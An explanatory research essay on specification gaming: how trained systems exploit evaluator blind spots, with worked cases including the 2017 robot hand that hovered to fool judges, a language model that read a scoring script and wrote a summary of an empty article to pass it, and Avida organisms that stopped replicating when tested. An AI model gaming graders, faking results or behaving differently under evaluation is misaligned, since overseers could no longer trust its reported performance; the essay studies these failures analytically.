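# How Trained Systems Exploit What Their Evaluators Cannot See, and When That Counts as Deception

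## How a learner can exploit an evaluator without knowing that one exists

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the *learner*, by trial and error. The learner acts, an *evaluator* scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the learner to make high-scoring actions more likely. The learner's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The evaluator can be a person, a set of automatic tests, or another trained model, and the score it gives is the *reward*. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot learning to put away a mug. The robot receives a positive reward for moving the mug towards the sink and a negative one for breaking it, and over many attempts its policy shifts towards whatever earned positive rewards.

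Evaluators make mistakes, and training can settle on behaviour that scores well because of a mistake. In 2017 a simulated robot hand, trained on human judgments of short video clips, ended up hovering between the camera and an object, where it only appeared to be grasping the object. Trial and error could have produced this misleading behaviour even if nothing inside the robot represented a person, a camera or a judgment. Whether it did, here and in similar cases, depends on how information about the judges' error got into the learner.

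### What a score does to a learner

In most systems of this kind, the "reward" is a score that goes to the training procedure, which uses it to alter the numbers that fix the policy. The policy itself never receives it, as Ringer (2022) points out in *Models Don't Get Reward*. Ringer compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from the ones that do and killing the others. After enough generations, this produces dogs that sit on command, though no dog has ever been rewarded with a biscuit. Artificial evolution, in which a computer copies programs with random changes and keeps the high scorers, works almost exactly like this. *Selection* here means any process, including evolution and reinforcement learning, that keeps or strengthens behaviour because it scored well.

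There is a tidy piece of mathematics for this. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970, also describes reinforcement learning. Take any trait of a learner's outputs, and let $s$ be how much of it a given output has. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step multiplies that output's probability. If the training step leaves each output's own trait score alone, the average level $T$ of the trait changes by

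$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

In words, a trait spreads to the extent that it appears in the outputs that training makes more likely. The equation has no term for what the learner knows or wants.

Suppose that in 100 attempts an untrained policy does a job properly twice, produces a fake that merely looks right ten times, and plainly fails 88 times. The evaluator cannot tell the proper jobs from the fakes, so it passes both. A training step that doubles the probability of every passing attempt leaves 4 proper jobs, 20 fakes and 76 failures. For the trait "fake", the covariance is 0.1, which is the rise from 10 to 20 per cent. If training continues this way until no failures remain, five attempts in six will be fakes, because the untrained policy produced fakes five times as often as proper jobs. In a real neural network the proportions would be less tidy, since all behaviours share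 the same parameters and one may improve faster than another, but training would still favour whatever passes.

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They gave some actions a trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones, and the equation closely matched both changes. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, rewarding only correctness. The equation again accounted closely for the change in how far wrong suggestions swayed the model. Selection cannot spread a trait that no output displays, so the learner must first produce the exploit at least once, by accident or otherwise.

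The breeding analogy also has a limit, which a commenter on Ringer's essay raised. Training by small adjustments starts from the current policy rather than choosing freely among all the policies that would score well, and it disfavours behaviour whose slightly clumsier versions score terribly. An exploit that raises the score a little even when done badly is therefore much easier to reach than one that has to be perfect from the start.

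### Specification gaming and its catalogues

Behaviour like this, which satisfies the stated objective without achieving what the designers wanted, is called *specification gaming*. Researchers had been swapping examples for years, mostly as funny stories, when Victoria Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind merged several people's collections into one public list in 2018, *Specification Gaming Examples*, and invited additions. The list had around 60 entries by April 2020, when *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explained the idea to a wider audience. Its first example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

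Language models show the same behaviour. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score highly by doing something its users would not want. Every frontier model they tested did so at least some of the time in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model gamed its specification more often, by between 32 and 170 per cent.

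The catalogues describe what happened well but are rather loose about why. In Krakovna's list, the robot hand of 2017 pretends to grasp in order "to trick the human evaluator", and simulated organisms "play dead". In the article by Krakovna and colleagues, the hand "learned to fool" its judge. Dharna and colleagues introduce the same case as one where optimization can lead a model to "deceptively" shape what a person sees. Yet a few pages earlier they describe programs that played the dungeon game NetHack by staying on the early levels and killing monsters for points, and remark that the programs "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". Both cases come from reinforcement learning, and the accounts give no evidence that the robot knew more than the NetHack programs did. The wording seems to differ because in the robot's case the error was a person's. It would be unfair to read a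 one-line entry in a list as a theory of mind, but people do quote these entries as evidence of machine deception, and the wording doesn't support that claim.

### Bugs, bad proxies and blind spots

The catalogues also group together exploits that work in different ways. Some depend on a bug in the simulated world or the scoring rule. In one example from Krakovna's list, an evolved program for landing aircraft produced forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded them as zero, which earned a perfect score. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earned points by hitting targets along the course. The trained boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets over and over, and anyone watching could see that it wasn't racing.

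Other exploits depend on a *reward model*, a network that engineers train to predict an evaluator's judgments and use in the evaluator's place. Such a network can be wrong about things that are in plain sight. The list describes a player of the Atari game Hero whose reward model rewarded shots that seemed about to hit a spider but narrowly missed. It also describes a robot that had to push an object onto a marker while a trained classifier judged its success. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way, and the classifier rated the attempt a success with full confidence, although the object was not on the marker. A person looking at the same pictures would have noticed this at once, so it makes sense to correct faults like these by collecting more human feedback, the remedy that Krakovna and colleagues mention.

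That remedy helps much less when the evaluator cannot see the difference between success and its imitation. More judgments from the same camera angle repeat the same error. Each evaluator has a *view*, the part of the situation it can observe when it gives a score, and a *blind spot*, a difference that matters to the task but does not affect the score. A clear example on Krakovna's list involves GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by randomly changing the code and keeping the versions that do better on tests. Given a broken sorting program, it produced one that always output an empty list. The test checked whether the output was in order but not whether it contained the right items. An empty list is in order, so the program passed.

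From here on, the subject is exploits of blind spots, though the boundary between these and other exploits is not sharp. The CoastRunners score could be described as an evaluator with a blind spot for finishing the race, and Dharna and colleagues, who sort their cases into flawed rewards and flawed environments, call that boundary fuzzy. A workable test is whether the relevant information ever reached the evaluator in a form it could have checked in the time it had. In the Hero player's case, the information did reach the reward model, which misread it, whereas the sorting program's evaluator never received the information in such a form.

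### Two explanations of the same behaviour

A learner may behave in a way that fits its evaluator's blind spot because training selected for that behavior. The policy then amounts to "in this situation, do that", and doesn't include the reason the action scored well in training. *Physics of RL*, an essay on how reward-seeking might emerge, describes the extreme case, in which a learner could memorize a table of good actions for every training situation without representing reward at all.

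In the other explanation, the learner *models the evaluator*. Some part of it represents what the evaluator sees, believes or rewards, and the learner uses that representation to choose its action. One setting in the study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues may illustrate this. A model had to summarize several articles, but the file for one was empty. In one transcript, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the scoring script, which checked only that answers had the right format, and then wrote a summary of the nonexistent article in that format. The model could learn about the blind spot by reading text during the task, whereas information about a blind spot could reach GenProg's random edits only through the scores.

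A learner that plans can itself be a product of selection. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained networks to forage in a simulated world, with no planning machinery built in, and found that the networks developed memory for food patches and a form of implicit planning. So knowing that a learner was trained only on reward does not tell us how it works inside. A commenter on *Physics of RL* observed that looking ahead and treating the grading process as part of the world are separate, and that a learner might do either without the other. For example, a program that plans twenty moves ahead in a game may have no representation of whoever is keeping score.

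Both explanations predict high scores, so high scores cannot show which is right. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that training strengthens whatever internal pattern caused the rewarded behaviour, so a bundle of rote habits and a single drive to get reward can fit the same training equally well. The two may lead to different behaviour later, when the situation changes. *Physics of RL* tentatively suggests that more varied training favours reasoning about the grader. In its toy model, that skill can carry over from one task to another, while a local habit helps mostly where the learner acquired it. The essay acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic, but its suggestion fits the intuition that a robot with one task and one camera would gain little from reasoning about its evaluators.

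### Changing what the evaluator can see

If the behaviour depends on a representation of what the evaluator can see, then changing what the evaluator can see should change the behaviour. An experimenter can check this by pausing training and adding a second camera, or a test that checks the list's contents. A learner that models its evaluator might adjust at once, while one with a selected habit should carry on until training resumes and no longer rewards the habit.

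The logic is close to a definition of agency that Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents*, where an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Their example of a system that would not adapt is a thermostat. If the heater it controls were replaced with a cooler, the thermostat would go on switching as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. They argue that most policies produced by reinforcement learning are like the thermostat, since they would change only with retraining. On their account, the training process adapts and so counts as the agent, while the finished policy generally does not.

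Researchers who study animal minds have worked with the same idea for longer. Ravens hide food faster and revisit it less when another raven is watching. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar and colleagues (2016) let birds learn that they could look through a peephole into the room where they hid food. Later, each bird hid food in that room while a loudspeaker next door played the sounds of another raven. When the peephole was open, the birds behaved as though they were being watched, even though there was no other raven whose gaze or posture they could react to.

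Even so, an immediate adjustment does not prove that the learner models anyone, because a rule selected by training can also respond to cues. Scrub-jays move their hidden food if another bird saw them hide it, and *After 150 years of watching*, a review of research on animal behaviour, describes a dispute over why they do this. Some researchers think the jays take the other bird's perspective, while others think they have learned to re-hide food when watched. A robot trained sometimes with one camera and sometimes with two could similarly acquire the rule "grasp properly when the second camera is there" without knowing what cameras are for. An immediate adjustment is therefore stronger evidence when it responds to a change that training never included, which is why the peephole is a better experiment than an open window.

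If the learner does not adjust when the evaluator changes, that is only weak evidence that it was unaware of the evaluator. It may have had no way to detect the change. For example, a policy that receives only the positions of its own joints cannot react to a new camera. The behaviour may also have begun as a plan and become a habit. Mallen and Shlegeris note that training may favour situation-specific responses over explicit reasoning because they are faster. If so, the reasoning that first found an exploit could disappear while the exploit remains.

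Where nobody has run such an experiment, researchers can still examine what inputs the learner had and whether any part of it could have represented the evaluator. This is enough to rule out knowledge of the evaluator in GenProg, because random edits to a sorting program cannot store such a representation. Ruling it out is much harder for a language model that can open the scoring script.

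## The robot gripper that only appeared to grasp, 2017

Almost everything known about the robot hand comes from three sentences and a short animation in OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The post announced a method for training programs from human judgments and described the hand near the end, among the method's problems. The robot was supposed to grasp items, but instead it moved its hand between the camera and the object, where it "only appeared to be grasping" the object. OpenAI then added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth, and wrote that this had addressed the problem.

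Krakovna and colleagues instead credit their animation of the hand to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), the research paper behind the blog post. But that paper contains no grasping task. Its main robotics experiments use eight simulated machines, including a one-legged hopper and a pendulum on a cart. The closest to a gripper is an arm that has to bring a green dot near a red one. Three further experiments taught backflips, moving forward on one leg, and driving level with other cars in a video game. The appendix reproduces the instructions for the paid judges, none of which concerns grasping. Christiano and colleagues describe the paper's linked videos as showing the behaviours from those three experiments and a failure in the game Pong.

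DeepMind, which developed the method jointly with OpenAI, published its own announcement a day earlier, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017). It discusses the Pong failure but does not mention the gripper. No new information has come to light since. Dharna and colleagues obtained new first-hand accounts for 16 of the 26 stories in their collection, but relied on OpenAI's post for this one.

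There is little doubt that the hand did this, but none of these sources gives the number of training runs, the number of judgments, the information that the policy received, or any measurement of the hand's behaviour before and after the white lines were added. The post doesn't state that the hand went on to grasp anything. OpenAI's *gathering human feedback* later announced an open-source version of the method with three main components: a reward predictor, an example learner and a web page for collecting judgments. Someone could use these to attempt a replication, but would have to guess the original settings.

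The training method is well documented, though. OpenAI presented the hand as an example of what "our system" can produce, so the hand's training probably followed the paper, at least in outline.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train programs on tasks, such as backflips, where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily demonstrate it or write a formula for it. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula to make the simulated hopper do a backflip. They got a more elegant flip from about 900 human judgments, which took less than an hour to collect. Amodei, who worked on both the paper and the post, gave an interview the following month, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017). He said that a short script can check for checkmate, but nobody can write one that checks whether a conversation went well.

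Researchers now call this approach *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It uses two neural networks, a policy and a reward model. The policy receives an observation $o$ and produces an action $a$. The reward model assigns a number $\hat r(o,a)$ to each observation-action pair. At the start, the policy acts randomly and the reward model has not been trained on the task.

As the policy acts, the software cuts clips of one to two seconds from the record. A judge watches two clips and chooses the better one, or answers "tie" or "can't tell". The judges in the paper typically took three to five seconds to answer. The software counts a tie as half a vote for each clip and discards every "can't tell".

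The reward model then has to explain the choices. Let $R_1$ be the sum of its predicted rewards over the first clip, and $R_2$ the sum over the second. It predicts that the judge will prefer the first clip with probability

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which statisticians have used since the 1950s to turn pairwise comparisons into scores. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Here, the probability that the judge prefers a clip depends only on the difference between $R_1$ and $R_2$. The judge has a 50 per cent chance of choosing either clip when their totals are equal, and about an 88 per cent chance of choosing a clip that is ahead by 2.

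Training adjusts the reward model to make the following quantity, the *loss*, as small as possible over all the stored comparisons:

$$\mathrm{loss} = -\sum \Big[\mu_1 \log \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(2 \succ 1)\Big].$$

Here $\mu_1$ is 1 if the judge chose the first clip, 0 if the judge chose the second, and ½ for a tie, and $\mu_2$ is the remainder. The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to what the judge actually chose. Suppose that judges prefer one kind of clip to another in a fraction $q$ of comparisons. Some calculus shows that the average loss is smallest when $\hat P$ equals $q$, which happens when

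$$R_1 - R_2 = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The best possible reward model reproduces the judges' choices, including any errors they make consistently.

Christiano and colleagues trained three copies of the reward model, each on a different random sample of the judgments, and averaged their outputs. To choose which clips the judges would see, the software drew about ten times as many pairs as it needed, compared the three copies' predictions for each pair, and sent the judges the pairs for which the predictions differed most.

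Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm kept adjusting the policy to increase its predicted reward. As it did so, the policy's new behaviour supplied new clips for people to judge, and their judgments updated the reward model. People saw only a small part of this behaviour. For the backflip, they spent less than an hour judging clips, while the policy had about 70 hours of simulated practice. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained, randomly moving policy, and the rate of new comparisons fell as training went on.

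The judges watched video, but in the paper's robotics tasks the reward model received the simulator's readings, such as positions and velocities. If the hand's training worked this way, the reward model may have had the object's exact position among its inputs. It could have used that position to separate real grasps from fake ones, but doing so would not have lowered its loss, because the difference didn't help predict the judges' choices.

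### An example with invented numbers

OpenAI published no figures for the hand, so the ones below are made up to show how the training could have gone wrong.

Suppose judges compare three kinds of clip: the hand grasps the object, hovers in front of it, or visibly misses it. The grasp and the hover look identical on the screen, so judges pick each half the time. Suppose they also prefer either one to a visible miss in 88 per cent of comparisons. If a miss scores 0, the formula gives the grasp and the hover the same score, $\log(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$.

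Early in training the policy is clumsy. When it moves to close its fingers around the object, it manages a real grasp in 5 per cent of attempts. When it moves its hand in front of the object, it produces a convincing hover in 60 per cent of attempts, because this takes much less precision. Everything else is a visible miss. The expected rewards of the two movements are

$$0.05 \times 2 = 0.1 \quad \text{for grasping}, \qquad 0.60 \times 2 = 1.2 \quad \text{for hovering}.$$

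If the policy chooses the hovering movement with probability $p$ and the grasping movement otherwise, its average reward is

$$J(p) = 1.2\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.1 + 1.1\,p.$$

This rises steadily with $p$, so the learning algorithm pushes $p$ up. After enough training the hand nearly always hovers.

The calculation uses two success rates, which depend on the hand and its clumsiness, and the scores, which come from the judges' choices. It has no term for a camera, a line of sight or a person's belief. The camera's position matters because it kept the judges from telling the two kinds of clip apart, but it affects the policy only by making the two scores equal. A learning algorithm can move towards the larger expected reward without any information about why it is larger.

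The hand learned to fake grasping both because the judges couldn't tell hovering from a real grasp and because hovering was easier. If the success rates had been swapped, with grasping working in 60 per cent of attempts and hovering in 5, the same flawed scores would have taught the hand to grasp properly, and probably nobody would have found out that the judges couldn't tell the difference. Later practice doesn't correct the problem, because once the hand can hover every time, it scores 2 per attempt, and a perfect grasp would score no higher.

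### What the white lines change

If the added depth cues let the judges recognise every hover as a miss, the hover's expected reward drops to 0. Grasping still earns 0.1, which is now the highest reward available, so training begins to favour it. Progress may be slow because only one grasping attempt in twenty earns anything.

Suppose the lines help only partly, and the judges now prefer the real grasp to the hover in 80 per cent of comparisons. By the formula, the hover's score falls by only $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, to about 0.61. Its expected reward is then $0.60 \times 0.61 \approx 0.37$, still more than three times what the clumsy policy gets from trying to grasp. Hovering earns more than trying to grasp until the judges choose the real grasp about 86 per cent of the time, almost as often as they would choose it over an obvious miss. A policy that had already mastered grasping would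 earn more by grasping, but training would push this one towards hovering and away from the practice it needs.

The lines may have ended the hovering entirely and let the hand learn to grasp. They may also have ended the hovering but left a hand that just missed, or only made the hovering rarer. The statement that the team "addressed this particular problem" is compatible with all three outcomes, so it would be useful to know what OpenAI measured.

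In every version, the lines affect the policy by changing which clips the judges choose. Those choices change the reward model, which changes what training reinforces. If the policy received only positions and velocities, the lines were not part of its input.

### Why the method's safeguards miss this error

Christiano and colleagues knew that human judges make mistakes, and they built in some protection. They assumed a 10 per cent chance that a judge answers at random, which changes the predicted probability to

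$$0.9\,\hat P + 0.05.$$

With this adjustment, the reward model doesn't have to fit every answer, so an occasional misclick on an obvious pair does little damage. But when a grasp and a hover have equal scores, $\hat P$ is 0.5 and the adjusted probability is also 0.5. The adjustment allows for random errors, so it doesn't correct for a judge who misreads the same scene in the same way every time. The software also held back about a third of the judgments from each copy of the reward model, to check whether the model had merely memorised the rest. Judgments of the hand would all have come from the same camera view, so the ones held back would contain the same mistake and the model would pass the check.

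Disagreement between the three copies of the reward model is supposed to direct human review to the clips where the system's predictions are least certain. But copies that learn from the same mistaken judgments should all learn to rate a hover as highly as a grasp. Their predictions for a pair of clips showing a hover and a grasp would then agree, and the pair would sit near the bottom of the queue for human review. This is an inference from how the method works, since OpenAI did not publish which clips the judges saw. When the hovering was new, the copies might well have disagreed about it, and the judges would have received those clips but approved them. Choosing queries by disagreement was also a rough method, and it made performance worse on some tasks in the paper's own tests.

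Judges could also press a "can't tell" button. Their instructions in the paper were to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", with a warning for the pendulum task that the pendulum would often be off the side of the screen. A judge can see that a pendulum is missing, but a hand in front of an object looks like a hand holding it, and a judge who feels sure has no reason to press the button.

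The team had run into a milder form of the same problem. The standard versions of their robotics tasks subtract points for large torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints. Judges can't see torques in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty. This made sense for comparing human feedback fairly with a known score. It would not have helped with the hand, because the judges couldn't see whether it had done the task, which was to grasp the object.

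The main safeguard was to keep collecting judgments throughout training. Leike and colleagues argued that this lets a person "spot and correct any undesired behaviours". Amodei similarly told Wiblin that people see the consequences of their earlier choices a little at a time and are then asked to judge again. Both arguments depend on the clips showing those consequences, but the clips of the hovering hand did not.

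More feedback could make the fakes more convincing. Some early hovers presumably left a visible gap between the hand and the object. Judges would mark those down, the reward model would learn to score them lower, and, if real grasps were still too hard, training would move the policy towards hovers without a visible gap. This is also an inference, but it requires only ordinary selection against the fakes that judges can detect. Later mathematical work deals more generally with evaluators who have a partial view.

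### The Pong agent, whose judge was right

The paper also documents a failure for which collecting more feedback is the right remedy, though people sometimes group it with the gripper failure. Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. In one test, they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, then continued training the policy with a reward model that received no new ones. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score. It played extremely long volleys, repeating the same sequence of movements indefinitely.

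For these tests the team replaced the human judges with a program that read the game's real score and always preferred the clip with more points. Every label was therefore correct, with no blind spot like the one the hand exploited. The error was in the reward model. As a policy improves, it reaches situations that never came up when it was playing badly, and a reward model without labels for those situations has to extrapolate. According to Leike and colleagues, the volleys arose because the reward model overestimated the value of unfamiliar play and training steered the policy towards whatever the model overestimated. An untrained player also probably loses far more points than it wins, so the early clips would have contained plenty of information about losing points and very little about winning them. Christiano and colleagues don't say this explicitly, but they do write that the early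 data captured only part of the true reward.

The problem largely goes away when labels arrive throughout training. With 3,300 labels from the score-reading program, the full method matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong. A human judge could have provided the same correction, because anyone comparing a clip of a won point with a clip of a continuing volley can see which is better.

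The hand is the reverse case. Even if its reward model had predicted the judges perfectly, the hand would still have hovered, as it does in the invented example. White lines on the Pong screen would have changed nothing, and neither, probably, would thousands more comparisons from the hand's original camera. More feedback helps the reward model predict the judges' choices, but it can't help the judges see whether the hand is holding the object.

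This case also casts some doubt on the method's premise that people can recognise success in tasks for which they cannot write a formula. For this task, a crude formula might have judged success better than people did, since a program could in principle have checked in the simulator whether the fingers were touching the object and whether the object moved with them.

### What the policy may have represented

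This shows that the hand's policy didn't need a representation of its judges, but it doesn't prove that the policy had none. How likely is it that one developed anyway?

That depends partly on the missing detail about the policy's inputs. In the paper's robotics tasks, the observations were readings such as positions and velocities. If the hand's policy received the same sort of input and the camera stayed in one place, then "between the camera and the object" was a location at a certain distance from the object on a certain side. A policy can learn to go to that location without any information about the camera. In the paper's Atari experiments, the policy received images. A policy trained on images from the judges' camera could have learned that reward follows when the hand overlaps the object in the image. This fact about images would be quite close to what the judges saw, but the policy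 could use it without representing anyone who looks at them.

The hand's training history is also evidence against a richer representation. OpenAI described its learners as starting with random actions, so the hand began with no knowledge of people, unlike a language model trained on a great deal of text about them. It could learn about the judges only through the reward. There was one task and, as far as anyone has reported, one camera angle, so a habit of moving to the right place would have been enough to satisfy the judges. The simplest explanation is that training selected that habit. I would be surprised if this were wrong, but nobody has published the evidence that would settle it.

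The training system as a whole, however, did contain a model of the evaluator, because the reward model was trained to predict the judges' choices. OpenAI's post describes the policy and the reward model as parts of a single AI that "gradually builds a model of the goal of the task". On that description, the AI represented what its evaluator rewarded, and that representation shaped its behaviour. But the policy doesn't consult the reward model when it acts, and the reward model outputs a single number for approval, which doesn't separate what is true from what the judge sees. The hand therefore modelled its evaluator only if the training process counts as part of the hand. Whether the hand deceived anyone is a separate question, which depends on the definition of deception.

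We would know more if OpenAI had paused the training, moved the camera and watched whether the hand followed it. OpenAI did change what the judges could see by adding the white lines, but the post does not record whether the hand's behaviour changed immediately or only after it was retrained on new judgments.

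## Digital organisms that stopped copying themselves when tested

As far as anyone has reported, the robot hand hovered whether or not a person was going to judge the clip. A learner that behaves differently during a test than afterwards looks much more as if it knows about its tester. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, saw similar behaviour more than twenty years ago in an experiment with very simple computer programs that copy themselves. He then changed the test twice and reported what happened each time.

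### Programs that copy themselves

Digital evolution reproduces the conditions for natural selection inside a computer. Programs copy themselves, sometimes with errors, and compete for limited space. Those that copy themselves fastest take over, without anyone having to score them.

Ofria worked with Avida, a software platform that he and two colleagues began developing in 1993. In *Avida*, Ofria and Wilke describe each organism as a list of instructions, typically 50 to 1,000, drawn from 26 kinds. It runs on a simulated processor with three registers, which hold one number each, and some further storage. The organism copies its own instructions one at a time, and the copying instruction occasionally writes a random instruction instead. The finished copy enters the simulated world, usually by replacing another organism.

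Organisms also receive numbers from their environment. An organism that outputs the correct result of certain logical operations on those numbers gets extra processor time, which it can use to copy itself faster. These operations, called *tasks*, are not easy to evolve. According to *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, the task AND needs at least nine instructions in the right order. The instruction set also includes comparisons, so an organism can do one thing when two numbers match and something else when they don't.

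### A test with the same numbers every time

The fullest account of Ofria's experiment is in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). Lehman and Clune's team asked researchers for stories about evolving programs that had surprised them, received 90 submissions and published 32 stories. Ofria and the other selected contributors became co-authors, so the account is first-hand.

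Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. A population can do well by performing more tasks and so copying faster, or by becoming less vulnerable to harmful mutations. He wanted to study only the second effect, so he set the software to pause at every mutation, run the mutant in an isolated test environment and measure how fast it copied itself. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the software deleted it. Otherwise the mutant stayed in the population.

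With every improvement deleted, replication rates should have stopped rising. They stayed constant for a while, but then started to climb again. Ofria found that his test environment gave the organisms the same input numbers every time, and that they had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. In the normal environment, where the numbers varied, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

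The evaluator was the filter that deleted fast mutants. It measured each mutant's speed on one fixed set of numbers, so it could not detect how fast the mutant would be on others. It deleted only mutants that were too fast, so an organism that didn't copy itself at all could pass. This would have seemed safe, since an organism that cannot reproduce leaves no descendants. Even a better test could not have reliably distinguished organisms that cannot reproduce from those that are only inactive. Ofria and Wilke explain that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually copy itself, so Avida's test environment sets a time limit and treats any program that hasn't copied itself by then as dead.

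Lehman and colleagues do not reproduce the code of any organism that did this, but ordinary mutation could plausibly have produced the behavior. A mutation might make an organism skip its copying routine when it reads a particular number that happens to be used in the test. The organism then passes because it doesn't copy itself during the test. In the normal environment, where it rarely meets that number, it copies itself at its old speed, so the mutation alone brings no advantage. But if a later mutation in the same lineage speeds up copying, the faster organism still stops copying in the test and passes. In other lineages, the test eliminates every such faster mutant. The tendency to stop copying in the test therefore spreads along with the faster copying it protects.

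The filter may even have preserved the halting. If the software measured parents in the same test, a parent that halted had a measured speed of zero. Any offspring that lost the halting response and copied itself during the test would then have looked faster than its parent, so the software would have deleted it.

A filter's rule determines which behaviours get past it. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) later ran Avida populations in which they disallowed harmful mutations instead of helpful ones. A mutant that appeared dead in a test would presumably have been among the first removed.

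Ofria told an earlier version of the story in the magazine Discover (2005), long before the collection appeared. In that version, the organisms also evolved a response to the test's numbers, but they responded by no longer processing the numbers, not by no longer copying themselves. They would have lost the speed bonus but might still have copied themselves. Either response would have let them survive the test, so the difference matters little for the argument, but it leaves some doubt about what the organisms actually did.

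Other records support parts of the story. Lehman and colleagues connect it to the research behind *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (Wilke, Wang and colleagues, 2001), a study of paired populations descended from 40 ancestors. In *Digital Evolution*, O'Neill (2003) quotes Ofria's colleague Richard Lenski describing a similar procedure, in which the team tested each mutation before it entered the population and allowed or disallowed it according to its effect. Together, these are good evidence that the group used such methods at about that time. The published accounts omit how many runs showed the halting and how many generations it took. Lehman and colleagues also chose their stories as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories can't be used to estimate how often such things happen. Avida is free to download and can record every mutation, so a replication seems feasible.

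### A test with random numbers

Ofria then gave the test environment random numbers from the same distribution as those in the normal environment, so the organisms could no longer recognise the test by its inputs. This helped, but replication rates kept rising.

The organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program without its own source of randomness can do this by using the randomness of its inputs. For example, it could perform a task only when the first number it reads is larger than the second. In Lehman and colleagues' example, an organism that performs a task half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, because half the time it shows no extra speed. Organisms that pass then live in the normal environment, where they again perform the task half the time and copy themselves faster on average.

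Some invented numbers show why doing a task half the time could be better than always doing it. Suppose an ordinary organism makes one copy of itself per round, and performing the task doubles that. An organism that performs the task with probability $p$ then averages $1+p$ copies. Suppose also that a fraction $m$ of the copies carry a mutation, harmless in itself, and that the filter tests only these. It deletes a mutant if the mutant happens to perform the task during the test, which it does with probability $p$. The average number of surviving copies per round is

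$$(1+p)(1-mp).$$

The ordinary organism never performs the task and has one surviving copy per round. If half of all copies carry a mutation, an organism that always performs the task makes two copies per round but loses every mutant among them, leaving $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, the same as the ordinary organism. An organism that performs the task half the time ($p = 0.5$) has $1.5 \times 0.75 = 1.125$ surviving copies, the most that any $p$ can achieve at this mutation rate. At lower mutation rates the best $p$ is higher, but the first mutant that always performed the task would never have survived its own test.

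These organisms now followed the same rule in the test as in the rest of their lives. The rule worked because the filter judged each mutant on a single sample of its behaviour. Repeating the test many times for each mutant would have revealed the higher average speed, but it would also have made the experiment much slower.

Ofria eventually fixed this by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the normal environment and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. An organism could benefit only by copying itself faster in that environment, and the filter now measured that speed. The Discover article doesn't mention a successful fix and quotes Ofria as saying "I can't get them to stop adapting", so either he found the solution later or the magazine left it out.

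### A response to the test without any idea of a tester

Lehman and colleagues write that the organisms "evolved to recognize" the test's inputs. This is true if "recognize" means only that they responded differently to those numbers. The organisms did not need to represent Ofria, the filter or the possibility of deletion. An instruction to halt on certain numbers would have been enough, and it would also have made an organism halt if the same numbers had appeared in the normal environment, where halting could only harm it.

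The organisms also had no opportunity to learn what the test was for, because those the filter deleted left no descendants and the survivors had never experienced deletion. The filter influenced the population only by determining which mutants remained in it.

Ofria's change to the inputs was much like moving the robot hand's camera partway through training. An Avida organism cannot work out a new strategy when its test changes. Once the familiar numbers were gone, the old response was useless, so performing tasks only some of the time had to arise through further mutation and selection. The account includes no timings, but given how Avida works, there is no other obvious way the new behavior could have arisen.

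Another story in the collection involves a similar mistake by the experimenters. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some successful networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every other object. Randomising the order solved the problem. It would be odd to say that these networks understood the researchers' schedule, or that the organisms that halted on Ofria's numbers understood his test.

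The story has nevertheless become an example in discussions of AI risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while people are testing it and shows its real aims once they can no longer stop it. Muehlhauser (2021) argued in *Treacherous turns in the wild* that this had already happened, citing Ofria's organisms in reply to people who found it unrealistic. He defines a treacherous turn as a system learning to detect when it is being tested, hiding its undesired properties then, and showing them at other times.

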